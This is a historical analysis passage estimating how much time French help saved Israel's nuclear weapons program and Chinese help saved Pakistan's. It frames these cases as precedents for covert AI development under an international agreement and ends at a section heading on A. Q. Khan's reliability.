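# Foreign state help for secret weapons programs, and whether a covert AI program could get the same

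## What counts as foreign help to a secret weapons program?

A clandestine weapons program is one whose existence or purpose a government hides from other states. Several governments have pursued nuclear weapons this way since the 1940s, some with another government's help. France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona. China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the 1980s. A patron is a state that knowingly gives another state's program help it could not easily get elsewhere, and the recipient is the state that gets the help.

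A secret weapons program can finish sooner if a foreign state supplies the hardest parts. How much sooner matters to anyone who wants to stop the program, because they need time to find it and act. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. If states agreed to ban or limit some kinds of AI development, a government that continued in secret might also look for a foreign patron, though it would want chips and models rather than uranium.

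### The steps to a first weapon

A first nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a working design, and the ability to make and assemble the components. The fissile material, highly enriched uranium or plutonium, forms the explosive core. Lack of it is the main constraint on building nuclear weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* also treats it as the biggest technical hurdle.

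Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium weapon needs. Enrichment raises that share to between 3.5 and 5 percent for a typical power reactor and to about 90 percent for a weapon. The isotopes are so alike that separating them is slow and expensive. Most plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, though some older ones used gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous barriers. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it from uranium, and reprocessing extracts it chemically from the used fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that reprocessing is easier than enrichment because it separates different elements. However, the used fuel is so radioactive that reprocessing requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

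The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, spent far more on producing bomb material than on designing the bombs. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium, had cost about $1.58 billion by the end of 1945, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, had cost $74 million.

The cost of a task doesn't show how hard it is, though. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, even though the physicist Edward Teller recalled a colleague advising him not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent. Much of what the staff acquired was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't get from drawings and manuals. Michael Aaron Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example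 of the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed, probably in part because they were also trying novel designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a program but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

Obtaining fissile material is usually the slowest step in building a nuclear weapon, but not always. Iran is the clearest exception. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, because it already had a large stock of partly enriched uranium. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) collects American officials' estimates for the remaining work, which ranged from several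 months to about a year. These estimates all predate the American and Israeli airstrikes that began in June 2025. The value of foreign help therefore depends on what is holding the program back. Before the strikes, a bomb design would have been worth more to Iran than another enrichment plant, but it would have been nearly useless to a state with no fissile material.

### Sensitive nuclear assistance

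The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, drew up the definition that much of the later argument relies on. A state receives "sensitive nuclear assistance" when a capable supplier state does any of the following:

- helps it design or build nuclear weapons;
- gives it significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material;
- helps it build enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material.

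Supplying key parts for one of these plants is enough to count as help. The definition excludes research and power reactors, uranium surveying and mining, fuel services, scientific exchanges, and bombers and missiles that might carry a weapon.

Kroenig concedes that the line is often fuzzy in practice, and some projects fall on both sides of it. Help with the reprocessing plant at Dimona counts, but help with the reactor that made the plutonium doesn't. Nor does North Korea's suspected help with a Syrian reactor in the 2000s. Even sensitive help can have an innocent explanation. Enrichment, for example, also makes fuel for most of today's power reactors, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out.

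Civil cooperation is the hardest thing to separate from a patron's help. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that even training scientists or supplying reactors makes a state more likely to seek and get the bomb. Kroenig's check on reactor supply pointed the other way. Alisa Carrigan (2007) observes in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful programs almost never recruit foreigners but often send their first generation of scientists abroad, which is a plausible reason why training would matter. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one went on to run South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. The country later built nuclear weapons, although it received no sensitive assistance under Kroenig's definition.

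The narrow definition still seems better for a question about time, because it identifies the steps where programs tend to stall. But it will miss some of the ways skills spread.

Theft is easier to distinguish from state help. When Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed its secrets to Moscow, the American government had no wish to help. Black-market purchases are not state help either, unless the seller's government is behind the sale. Kroenig counts Pakistan's exports of enrichment technology through the engineer A. Q. Khan's network as state help. His reason, reported in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of a later book, is that Khan acted with the government's acquiescence and support.

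One program can draw on several of these channels. Pakistan appears to have got its knowledge of enrichment from Khan's earlier work at Urenco, a European enrichment company, and its bomb design from China. Any time Pakistan saved therefore has more than one possible cause.

### Who received it

Kroenig found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000, and admitted a case only if at least two sources confirmed it.

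| Recipient | Year of first help | Supplier | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment |
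| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |

Anyone who thinks Khan was freelancing should strike out Libya and North Korea and leave Iran with China as its only supplier.

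The list treats help as a yes-or-no matter, which hides large differences in how much help countries got. Israel got a plutonium plant, a weapon design, training in French facilities and permission to observe French nuclear tests. Egypt is in the same table, but Kroenig's text cites it as a country that looked for a patron for decades and never got substantial help. The table also omits the highly enriched uranium that, by Kroenig's own account, China sent to Pakistan along with a weapon design.

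The list also includes countries that had no secret bomb program when the help began. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) records when states had weapons programs, and it lists one under way in eight of the twelve recipients when the help began. Japan's had ended in 1945. Algeria, Egypt and Libya have no entry, which is hard to defend for Libya, since it later agreed to give up its program. A supplier to a country with no weapons program does not count as a patron here, whatever it sold.

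A weapons program can also be secret without being illegal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, bars its non-nuclear members from making nuclear weapons. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) explains that the treaty also bars these members from seeking or receiving any help in making such weapons. Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they hid their programs without breaching the treaty. Their patrons, France and China, were not bound by it in its early years either, because both declined to join, according to a history on the website Bunk.

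### How help could save time

Kroenig proposes four ways a patron makes the work easier. He gives examples rather than measurements, and not all four are about speed.

A patron can supply a proven design for an enrichment plant or an implosion weapon, the type that squeezes its core with conventional explosives. Such plans are not public, so without help a state's engineers have to work out the design themselves instead of copying one. Kroenig's example is Pakistan, which would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without China's design. Dennis thinks that design had a minimal effect on speed, because the Pakistanis still had to learn for themselves how to build the weapon. A blueprint saves design time, which may be a small part of the total.

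Help with trial and error addresses the problem Dennis raises more directly. Iraq spent 1981 to 1991 trying one enrichment method after another, including centrifuges and lasers, before it settled on separating the isotopes with magnets. By contrast, when China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Of the four mechanisms, this one is the most obviously linked to time, and it depends on the patron sending people as well as equipment.

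The third is lower cost. Suppliers with a strategic motive often charge little or nothing. From 1958 to 1960, for example, the Soviet Union "loaned" China key components for its enrichment and reprocessing plants. But a lower price shortens a program only if a lack of money was delaying it, so a discount may not save an oil-rich government any time.

The last mechanism is less exposure to outside pressure. An imported plant can bring a state close to a weapon before anyone has organized a response. Kroenig argues that this happened with Israel, where Washington understood the extent of the program too late to have good options. Opponents then have less time to act, even if the import saves the program's engineers no time. Carrigan adds that experienced people need fewer experiments and less spare material, which makes a program easier to hide. But foreign supply doesn't always protect a program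 from outside pressure. Iraq bought the Osiraq reactor from France, and Israel bombed it in 1981.

### Dating a start and a finish

Estimating how much time foreign help saved requires knowing how long the program took, but researchers have no agreed start or end point for measuring "time to the bomb". Jo and Gartzke count from the year a country's top leader authorized a weapons program. That date is often missing for undeclared programs, so they use the year nuclear activity visibly increased. As a result, a well-hidden program tends to look as though it started later and moved faster than it did.

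They date the start of Israel's program to 1955, on what they call circumstantial evidence, and its finish to 1966, when the components were ready for assembly. The historian Avner Cohen, whose interviews they cite, puts the first device in 1967 and deployment in 1969. The program therefore took eleven, twelve or fourteen years, depending on which endpoint is used. Counting from the arrival of French help gives about eight years, though Kroenig dates that arrival to 1958 in one passage and 1959 in another.

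The length of Pakistan's program is even harder to measure. The program began in 1972. Jo and Gartzke date its completion to 1987, based on a broad hint from Khan, while Kroenig dates its first assembled weapon to 1990. Pakistan tested a weapon in 1998. The program therefore took 15, 18 or 26 years, depending on which event counts as the finish. Even the three-year gap between the first two dates could easily be as large as the time saved by foreign help that researchers hope to detect.

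Nuclear tests don't settle whether or when a country acquired weapons. India exploded a device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke date its weapons to 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. Israel has never announced a test. Scholars also disagree on how many programs there were. Jo and Gartzke list 21 countries, while Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 17 that launched a program, ten of which acquired deliverable weapons. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Montgomery and Sagan complain that researchers rarely test whether their findings hold if they use different dates.

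Even agreed dates would show only how long a program took. The time saved by foreign help also depends on how long the same country would have taken alone, which nobody observed. Any estimate of it rests on a comparison with another country or on a judgment about what the recipient's own engineers could have done.

### Terms for the AI case

A covert AI program is AI development that a government hides from the other parties to an agreement that forbids or limits it. Unlike the Israeli and Pakistani bomb programs, it would by definition breach that agreement. Its nearest counterpart to fissile material is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of one H100, a data-center chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Training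 produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A developer who cannot get the weights may still use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

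## How much time did French help save Israel?

French help probably brought Israel's first bomb forward by about five years. That figure comes from comparing Israel's program with France's, and reasonable changes to the assumptions give estimates from two to ten years. The estimate also assumes that Israel would have kept going without French help, which is open to doubt.

### Israel looks for a supplier

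Israel set up an atomic energy commission in 1952 under Ernst David Bergmann, an organic chemist. Israeli scientists developed a process for extracting uranium from low-grade ore and another for making heavy water, water rich in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. A reactor with enough heavy water can run on natural uranium and make plutonium, so its owner doesn't need an enrichment plant. But Israel could make only laboratory quantities of heavy water, according to Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987), and it had no reactor to use it in.

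The bomb project began as a feasibility study soon after David Ben-Gurion returned as prime minister in 1955. He asked Shimon Peres, the director general of the defense ministry, to work out how Israel could build the infrastructure for nuclear explosives. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Bergmann argued for self-reliance, while Peres thought Israel had to find a foreign supplier and buy the most complete package on offer.

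In July 1956, even Bergmann asked the United States for help with a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor and for ten tons of heavy water. Washington replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would need stricter safeguards (inspections and accounting to check for military use), and Israel dropped the request. It later accepted a 1-megawatt American research reactor, which started up at Soreq in June 1960 and served as cover for the much larger project in the Negev desert.

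### Suez and the 1957 agreements

In September 1956 Peres and Bergmann met the heads of France's atomic energy commission, the CEA. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who attended, described the meeting in *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993). He remembered the Israelis asking for something like a nuclear capacity and arguing that the Americans would probably guarantee Israel's existence once they saw it moving toward nuclear independence. The French and Israeli commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor, without a reprocessing plant.

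A month later, British, French and Israeli leaders met secretly at Sèvres to plan an attack on Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal. Cohen and Burr write that the reactor deal received top-level political approval there. The Jerusalem Post article *The French connection and Israel's alleged nuclear prowess* treats even an informal deal at Sèvres as doubtful.

The Suez war humiliated France. American and Soviet pressure forced the attackers to stop, and the Soviet Union threatened all three with nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt believed that this turned the prime minister, Guy Mollet, from a lukewarm supporter of a French bomb into a determined one. Once France was determined to build its own bomb, Peres could be franker about what Israel wanted. André Finkelstein, another CEA official, gave Suez less weight. In *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993), he agreed that it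 was a strong incentive for the French bomb, but he thought French sympathy for Israel predated the war. He added that the CEA was keen to export almost anything.

Over the next year the plan grew from a small research reactor to a large one, comparable to G-1, the plutonium reactor at Marcoule in southern France, and a reprocessing plant was added. Francis Perrin, the CEA's high commissioner, was happy to help Israel start in atomic energy but balked at the reprocessing plant for days or weeks. Goldschmidt said he finally got Perrin's signature in the courtyard, as Perrin was getting into his car.

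The French government was by then close to collapse. Ginsburg retells the story in *A back-dated deal with a toppled French PM*, drawing on Michael Bar-Zohar's biography of Peres. On September 30, 1957, Peres went to see the foreign minister, Christian Pineau, who feared that American sanctions would cripple France's own nuclear work. Pineau signed after Peres assured him that the reactor was for peaceful purposes and that Israel would consult France before changing that. The government lost a vote that night, and the next morning Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, who was no longer prime minister, signed a paper dated the previous day.

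The Center for Israel Education also says he signed on October 1 but wrote the date as September 30. Cohen and Burr date the Dimona agreement to October 3 in one passage and October 30 in another. October 30 may be a slip for September 30, and October 3 could be the date of a follow-up document. These discrepancies don't change the estimate of time saved, which is uncertain by years.

### Building Dimona

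Excavation at Dimona was under way by mid-1958. A French engineering company led the reactor work under a false name because it feared an Arab boycott. The French company Saint-Gobain had a separate contract for the reprocessing plant. The Atomic Heritage Foundation repeats an allegation that as many as 2,500 French people were living in Dimona by the end of the 1950s, and that their letters home went through a sham post-office box in Latin America. Even if that number is inflated, France sent workers as well as drawings.

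The reactor was rated at 24 megawatts. Finkelstein agreed with his interviewer that the Israelis had asked for a design they could enlarge, that people in France understood why, and that Israel later raised the power to 40 megawatts. The reactor started up in 1963, and the French handed it over around the turn of the year.

The reprocessing plant came last. French sources quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) say it was completed around 1965, after some delays. Plutonium production reportedly began in 1966. The plant extended six stories underground, and American inspectors who visited Dimona in the 1960s never found it.

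Just before the June 1967 war, Israel assembled two or three implosion devices for the first time, using plutonium cores from Dimona. It planned to explode one as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* reports that outsiders learned this only in 2017, from a participant's posthumous testimony. The project had taken a little under ten years from the French signature to the first devices.

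### Heavy water and uranium from elsewhere

Israel also got help from Norway, which sold it 20 tons of heavy water. Foreign Policy calculates, from the needs of similar Indian reactors, that Dimona required about 18 tons at its original power. Norsk Hydro was the obvious seller, but it pulled out because it feared losing its fertilizer customers in the Arab world, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*. Noratom, a company that promoted Norway's nuclear industry, took over the sale. It bought back heavy water that it had sold to Britain, and the British shipped it straight to Israel.

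British officials sold Israel heavy water without requiring that it be used peacefully. The Washington Times (2005), citing declassified British papers, reported that the sale took place in 1958 for about $2.7 million, and that civil servants arranged it without telling their own ministers or the Americans. The Norwegian foreign ministry's agreement with Israel, dated February 25, 1959, did include a pledge of peaceful use and a right of inspection. Foreign Policy argues that Israel must have broken the pledge, since Dimona had no other plausible source for its first load of heavy water. The United States sent another 3.9 tons in 1963, also under a peaceful-use pledge.

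The French journalist Pierre Péan has claimed that France secretly flew heavy water to Israel in 1960. No such transfer appears in American records, and Norwegian government sources say none appears in Norway's.

A lack of heavy water could easily have delayed the project. Goldschmidt thought that France's own program would have run three years later without Norwegian supplies. But getting heavy water from Britain probably saved Israel no time, because Norway had said in early 1956 that it could not deliver before the end of 1960, and the reactor wasn't ready until 1963. A flat refusal by Norway would have mattered much more than the wait for delivery.

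Uranium was easier to replace. France lent and sold uranium to Israel, on terms that Goldschmidt remembered only vaguely. Around 1964, the French learned that Israel was looking for other suppliers without telling them, and they stopped supplying it. By early 1965, Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina.

### De Gaulle's order

Charles de Gaulle came to power in June 1958, when work at Dimona had barely started. Goldschmidt believed that the two countries' militaries ended their contacts on weapons at about that point, but construction went on for two more years. He guessed that Jacques Soustelle, the pro-Israeli minister in charge of atomic energy, told de Gaulle that Dimona was his own business. Eventually the foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, pressed de Gaulle to stop the plutonium plant.

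In 1960 the French government ordered work on the plant and deliveries of material for it to stop, but agreed to finish the reactor. Finkelstein saw the order as a gesture to Arab governments while de Gaulle sought peace in Algeria, and suspected that de Gaulle knew the work would continue.

The French work continued because the two governments compromised. Official French help would end, but French companies could complete the contracts they had already signed. Saint-Gobain carried on with the reprocessing plant. Finkelstein repeated a story from the man who ran the French company on the project. When the French government ordered him to dismiss his staff, the Israelis founded a new company the same day and hired the same people. The story is secondhand and perhaps too neat. Goldschmidt always believed that equipment deliveries had stopped in 1960, and said he didn't know how the Israelis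 had managed afterward.

Accounts differ on when the help ended because they count different things as French help. According to a biography of Peres, as summarized by The Jerusalem Post, the two countries agreed to end cooperation in 1961. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, dates sensitive assistance from 1959 to 1965, which includes the companies' work after de Gaulle's order. The later date is more useful for measuring time saved, because the companies' engineers were the ones finishing the plant.

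### What France supplied

French help with the buildings is well documented, but the evidence of help with the bomb itself is weak. In December 1960 Couve de Murville told the American secretary of state that France had helped build the reactor. French officials kept quiet about the reprocessing plant for much longer. Perrin confirmed it in a newspaper interview in 1986, after the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu had revealed details of Dimona, and said France had also cooperated on weapon design.

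| French help | Strength of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Documented | French and Israeli statements to Washington from December 1960 |
| Training | Documented | Bergmann told an American diplomat in 1958 that Israel sent students to French nuclear centers |
| Reprocessing plant | Strong testimony | Perrin in 1986, Goldschmidt in 1993 |
| Uranium | Documented in outline | Official French statements; the terms rest on Goldschmidt's memory |
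| Weapon design | Disputed testimony | Perrin said France helped; Goldschmidt did not know where Israel's design came from |
| Access to French nuclear tests | Disputed | Persistent rumors, with no proof |

Perrin was the more senior witness on weapon design, and he was speaking about his own decisions. But France had no tested bomb until February 1960, so it had little proven design knowledge to give when the deal was signed. Goldschmidt stressed that the French themselves did not know how to make a bomb in 1956. He was puzzled that Israel had a design it had not tested, and he speculated about American help. Bar-Zohar's biography partly supports Perrin, since it describes an earlier secret agreement on nuclear weapons research.

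Israeli access to the French tests is more doubtful. Kroenig counts it as part of the French help. Finkelstein did not believe that any Israelis attended the first test in the Sahara, but he wasn't certain. Goldschmidt had no direct knowledge but thought such visits would have been impossible once de Gaulle was in charge.

### What France got in return

France mostly got money from the deal. Israel paid the CEA a large sum in cash for its know-how, on top of what it paid the companies. According to Finkelstein, Mollet agreed to sell the reactor but insisted on a very high price, and the deal obliged Israel to buy two dilapidated French ships. Goldschmidt said that selling a reactor abroad would also earn an atomic energy commission respect, and that his colleagues regretted only that they couldn't announce the sale.

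Israel had earlier sold France a method for treating low-grade uranium ore. Bergmann offered the method, which his scientists had developed, to the CEA in about 1953. He asked for 100 million old francs and got about 60 million, and the French received five or six volumes explaining the process. The United States published the same method in 1955, so the purchase gave France access to it perhaps two years early.

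Some accounts go further and describe the two programs as near equals. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapons history, says they had similar expertise in the early 1950s and that Israeli scientists worked on the Marcoule reactor and reprocessing plant. Goldschmidt and Finkelstein both rejected the idea that France depended on Israeli help. National pride may have influenced their answers, but the dates support them, since France had been running reactors since 1948 and Israel didn't have one until 1960. Finkelstein did recall a few Israelis working on conventional explosives and rockets at a research institute in eastern France.

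The programs overlapped more clearly in their timing. When Bourgès-Maunoury signed, France had not finished its own reprocessing plant at Marcoule. That plant opened in July 1958 and, after unexplained trouble, reached production scale only around January 1959, according to the CIA's *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1959). France was still learning reprocessing while selling that skill to Israel, and Saint-Gobain gained practice by building a second plant.

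### Working out the time saved

Without France, Israel would have had to design and build a reactor large enough to make plutonium, learn to handle intensely radioactive fuel, and then build a plant to reprocess it. France's own program is the best available guide to how long that takes, because the CIA called the coming French bomb an almost completely native effort. But France had some early advantages, since Goldschmidt had worked on plutonium chemistry during the war and Norway had supplied heavy water.

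| Step | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| First research reactor running | Late 1948 | June 1960, supplied by the United States |
| Work begins at the plutonium site | 1954 | 1958 |
| First plutonium reactor running | January 1956 | 1963 |
| Reprocessing plant finished | July 1958 | About 1965 |
| Weapons-grade plutonium | Summer 1959 | 1966 |
| First device | February 1960 (tested) | 1967 (assembled) |

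France took about five years to go from breaking ground to weapons-grade plutonium, and Israel took about eight with French builders on site. Comparing construction times alone would therefore imply, absurdly, that French help delayed Israel by three years.

This comparison leaves out France's preparation. Before breaking ground at Marcoule, France had spent years running a small reactor and extracting tiny amounts of plutonium, beginning with a few milligrams by 1950. It finished a pilot reprocessing plant only in early 1954. Israel did none of this before 1957. It bought the results and the help of people who had just done the work. A fairer comparison starts with France's first reactor, about ten and a half years before France had weapons-grade plutonium.

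What that implies for Israel depends on when its clock would have started and how fast it would have worked:

- **Two years saved.** Israel starts in October 1957 and matches the French pace. It has plutonium in the spring of 1968. This is generous to Israel, which had no research reactor in 1957 and a much smaller industrial base.
- **Four to five years saved.** Israel matches the French pace but starts in June 1960, when the American reactor at Soreq gives its staff something to learn on. It has plutonium around the end of 1970.
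- **Ten years saved.** Israel starts in June 1960 and takes half as long again as France. It has plutonium in early 1976.

The slower pace in the last case comes from the reactors. France's second reactor at Marcoule, G-2, took about three years and five months from the start of construction to start-up, according to the World Nuclear Association's *G-2 (Marcoule)*. Dimona's took about five years. Politics or the difficulty of building secretly in a desert may explain some of the difference.

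The best single estimate of the time French help saved Israel seems to be about five years. Without that help, Israel would probably have worked more slowly than France did, which suggests a larger saving. But it would also have started later than France, after the 1955 Geneva conference had released a good deal of nuclear research, so its engineers could have skipped some of France's experiments. There is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

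American inspectors made a much lower estimate for part of the work. After visiting Dimona in January 1964, they judged that Israel could, without outside help, produce its first device within two or three years of deciding to. That included time to build a reprocessing plant, which they wrongly believed Israel didn't have. A later team thought a plant could be built within 12 to 18 months. If the 1964 team was right, Israel could have started its own plant that January and had a bomb by early 1967 at the latest, slightly earlier than it did with the French plant.

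The inspectors' estimate would mean that French help with the plutonium plant saved Israel almost no time, which is hard to believe. The inspectors wanted to know how little warning Washington might get, so they had reason to choose short times. France had needed three years to build its own plant and roughly another to get weapons-grade plutonium out of it, even after running a pilot plant. The Israelis the inspectors met had also spent years working beside French engineers. Still, if the estimate was even roughly right, most of the time saved came from the reactor, which Kroenig doesn't count as sensitive assistance.

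Whatever design help France provided probably saved less time. Israel assembled its first devices about a year after plutonium production began, which suggests that the designers were nearly ready and waiting for material. They had been able to work for most of a decade during construction. France took about six years from starting weapons research in about 1954 to testing a bomb in 1960, and Israel could have taken considerably longer without delaying its first device.

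### Would Israel have built the bomb without France?

The argument that Israel would have built nuclear weapons without French help rests on its scientists' skill and its government's determination. Bergmann's chemists had developed a uranium process that matched an American one before the Americans published theirs. Ben-Gurion wanted a deterrent badly enough to deceive Israel's most important friend. Israel also kept the project going when France tried to withdraw in 1960.

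That last point is weaker than it looks, because Israel kept the project going with French staff. Finkelstein described Israel as a small country with a few top scientists. The American inspectors of 1964 called Dimona "an ambitious project for a country with Israel's capabilities". When they returned in January 1965, they found organizational confusion and low morale among senior staff. But Israel stage-managed these visits, so what the inspectors saw is poor evidence of how Dimona actually ran.

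The opposing case is that without France there would have been no project to speed up. The United States would not sell a plutonium-producing reactor without strict inspections. Cohen and Burr mention Norway as a possible fallback, but its foreign ministry insisted on safeguards even for heavy water. They also argue that Dimona was so fragile in its early years that American pressure on France and Norway could have ended it if Washington had found out a year or two sooner.

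If Israel had built the program alone, Washington could not have pressured the French government over it. But the program would have been far from finished in 1963, when President Kennedy was pressing Israel hardest over Dimona. On the five-year estimate, Israel would still have had no plutonium when the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Each extra year would also have given an Israeli prime minister another chance to trade the project away.

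Ben-Gurion never had to decide whether to back Bergmann's slower route, the choice that would settle the matter. Israel gave up on an American reactor in 1956 when Washington insisted on safeguards, and it did not then start building one itself, but by that time Peres was already talking to the French.

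## How much time did Chinese help save Pakistan?

Chinese help probably saved Pakistan about two years, less than half of what French help saved Israel. China gave Pakistan the design of a tested bomb and, reportedly, enough weapons-grade uranium for two weapons, while Israel got neither from France. But the Chinese help came late, after Pakistani engineers had spent years on their own centrifuges and bomb design. The estimate ranges from zero to about four years, mostly because sources disagree about when Pakistan had its first usable weapon.

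### Pakistan starts without China

After Pakistan lost a war with India in December 1971, its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, ordered the country's nuclear establishment to build a bomb within three years, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), under Munir Ahmed Khan, took on the work. It initially planned to use plutonium and counted on a French reprocessing plant, which France later declined to finish. In March 1974, two months before India's first nuclear test, the PAEC set up a group to work on the weapon itself.

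Pakistan could draw on its own trained scientists and engineers. About 500 of them studied in North America and Europe between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s, according to Quwa's *Pakistan's Nuclear Program Was Never Just a Weapons Grab*.

A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who worked on Urenco's centrifuges in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto in 1974 to offer his services and returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen blueprints, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He soon had his own laboratory at Kahuta, independent of the PAEC. In a television interview reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2009), Khan dated his first successful enrichment to April 6, 1978. Pakistan was therefore enriching uranium, if only in tiny amounts, several years before China is said to have sent any.

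### The understanding with China

China and Pakistan were both hostile to India, and China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since 1965, when the United States stopped selling weapons to India and Pakistan. CIA records date the nuclear relationship to 1974, when China verbally agreed to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) reports that China made a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology.

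Bhutto met the dying Mao Zedong that year. According to the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), which summarizes Washington Post reporting, this meeting set the terms of the exchange. In September Khan traveled to Beijing with the Pakistani delegation to Mao's funeral and briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on the technology he had stolen.

The understanding seems to have produced little at first. In 1977 China was offering fuel services and technical help for Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi. Two years later an American arms control official told a presidential advisory committee that he didn't think China was helping the weapons program. When the CIA wrote *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (1979), American officials had no hard evidence of such help.

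Pakistan's most important request to China probably came in 1981. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, describes it in *Eating Grass* (2012), which the blogger Milan quotes in *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program*. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, and some of Pakistan's own centrifuges had crashed. These events convinced General Zia-ul-Haq, who by then ruled Pakistan, that an air strike or a natural disaster could wreck the program, so he sent a general and A. Q. Khan to ask China for bomb-grade uranium and a bomb design.

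Feroz Khan dates the delivery to 1981. The Washington Post dated it to 1982, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009), and reported that a Pakistani military transport plane carried the uranium and a blueprint from Ürümqi, China. The design was for the bomb that China exploded in its fourth nuclear test, in 1966, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

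A. Q. Khan put the weapons-grade uranium at 50 kg. He also listed 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Ten tons contained natural uranium, and five contained uranium already enriched to 3 percent.

### Centrifuges for China

Technology was part of what Pakistan gave China in return. In *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife*, Khan said that Pakistan had put up a centrifuge plant for China at Hanzhong and sent 135 planeloads of machines, valves, gauges and other equipment. Teams from each country spent weeks at a time in the other. China had been enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses far more electricity than centrifuges do, so the stolen European centrifuges were valuable to it. France, by contrast, had mostly wanted money from Israel.

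The exchange weakens Kroenig's example of Chinese technicians helping Pakistan get its enrichment plant working. A State Department paper of June 1983 reported that Pakistan had asked China for help with enrichment. But Burr thinks that American references to Chinese "involvement" in Pakistan's enrichment program probably concern the centrifuge technology Pakistan was sharing with China. Some of the Chinese visitors may therefore have come to learn, though they could also have taught something, since China had long experience of handling uranium hexafluoride.

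The exchange may even have slowed Pakistan's program, because any engineer or machine sent to Hanzhong wasn't available at Kahuta. Khan said only that the cooperation lasted 15 years, so there's no way to tell whether Pakistan sent the equipment while its own plant was short of it.

### Magnets and reactors

China kept helping into the 1990s. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Koch and Topping, 1997) describes a heavy-water reactor that Pakistan was building at Khushab with clandestine Chinese assistance. The reactor was outside international inspection and would give Pakistan a source of plutonium. The paper also mentions an allegation that a Chinese state company supplied 40 tons of heavy water. China was also building a much larger power reactor at Chashma, but that one was under inspection.

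In 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts. The National Security Archive (2004) suggests that Beijing may not have controlled the sale, because its authorities could no longer oversee everything Chinese companies did. After American protests, China declared in May 1996 that it would not assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. The Clinton administration told Congress in 1997 that it had no direct evidence of equipment or material going to such facilities in Pakistan since the declaration.

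None of this can have sped up Pakistan's first weapon, because Pakistan had one by 1990 even on the later of the usual dates. Pakistan could have used the magnets to keep centrifuges running or to build new ones, and Khushab gave it a second route to fissile material. Any time that Chinese help saved before the first bomb must have come from the design, the weapons-grade uranium or the feedstock.

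### How far to trust Khan

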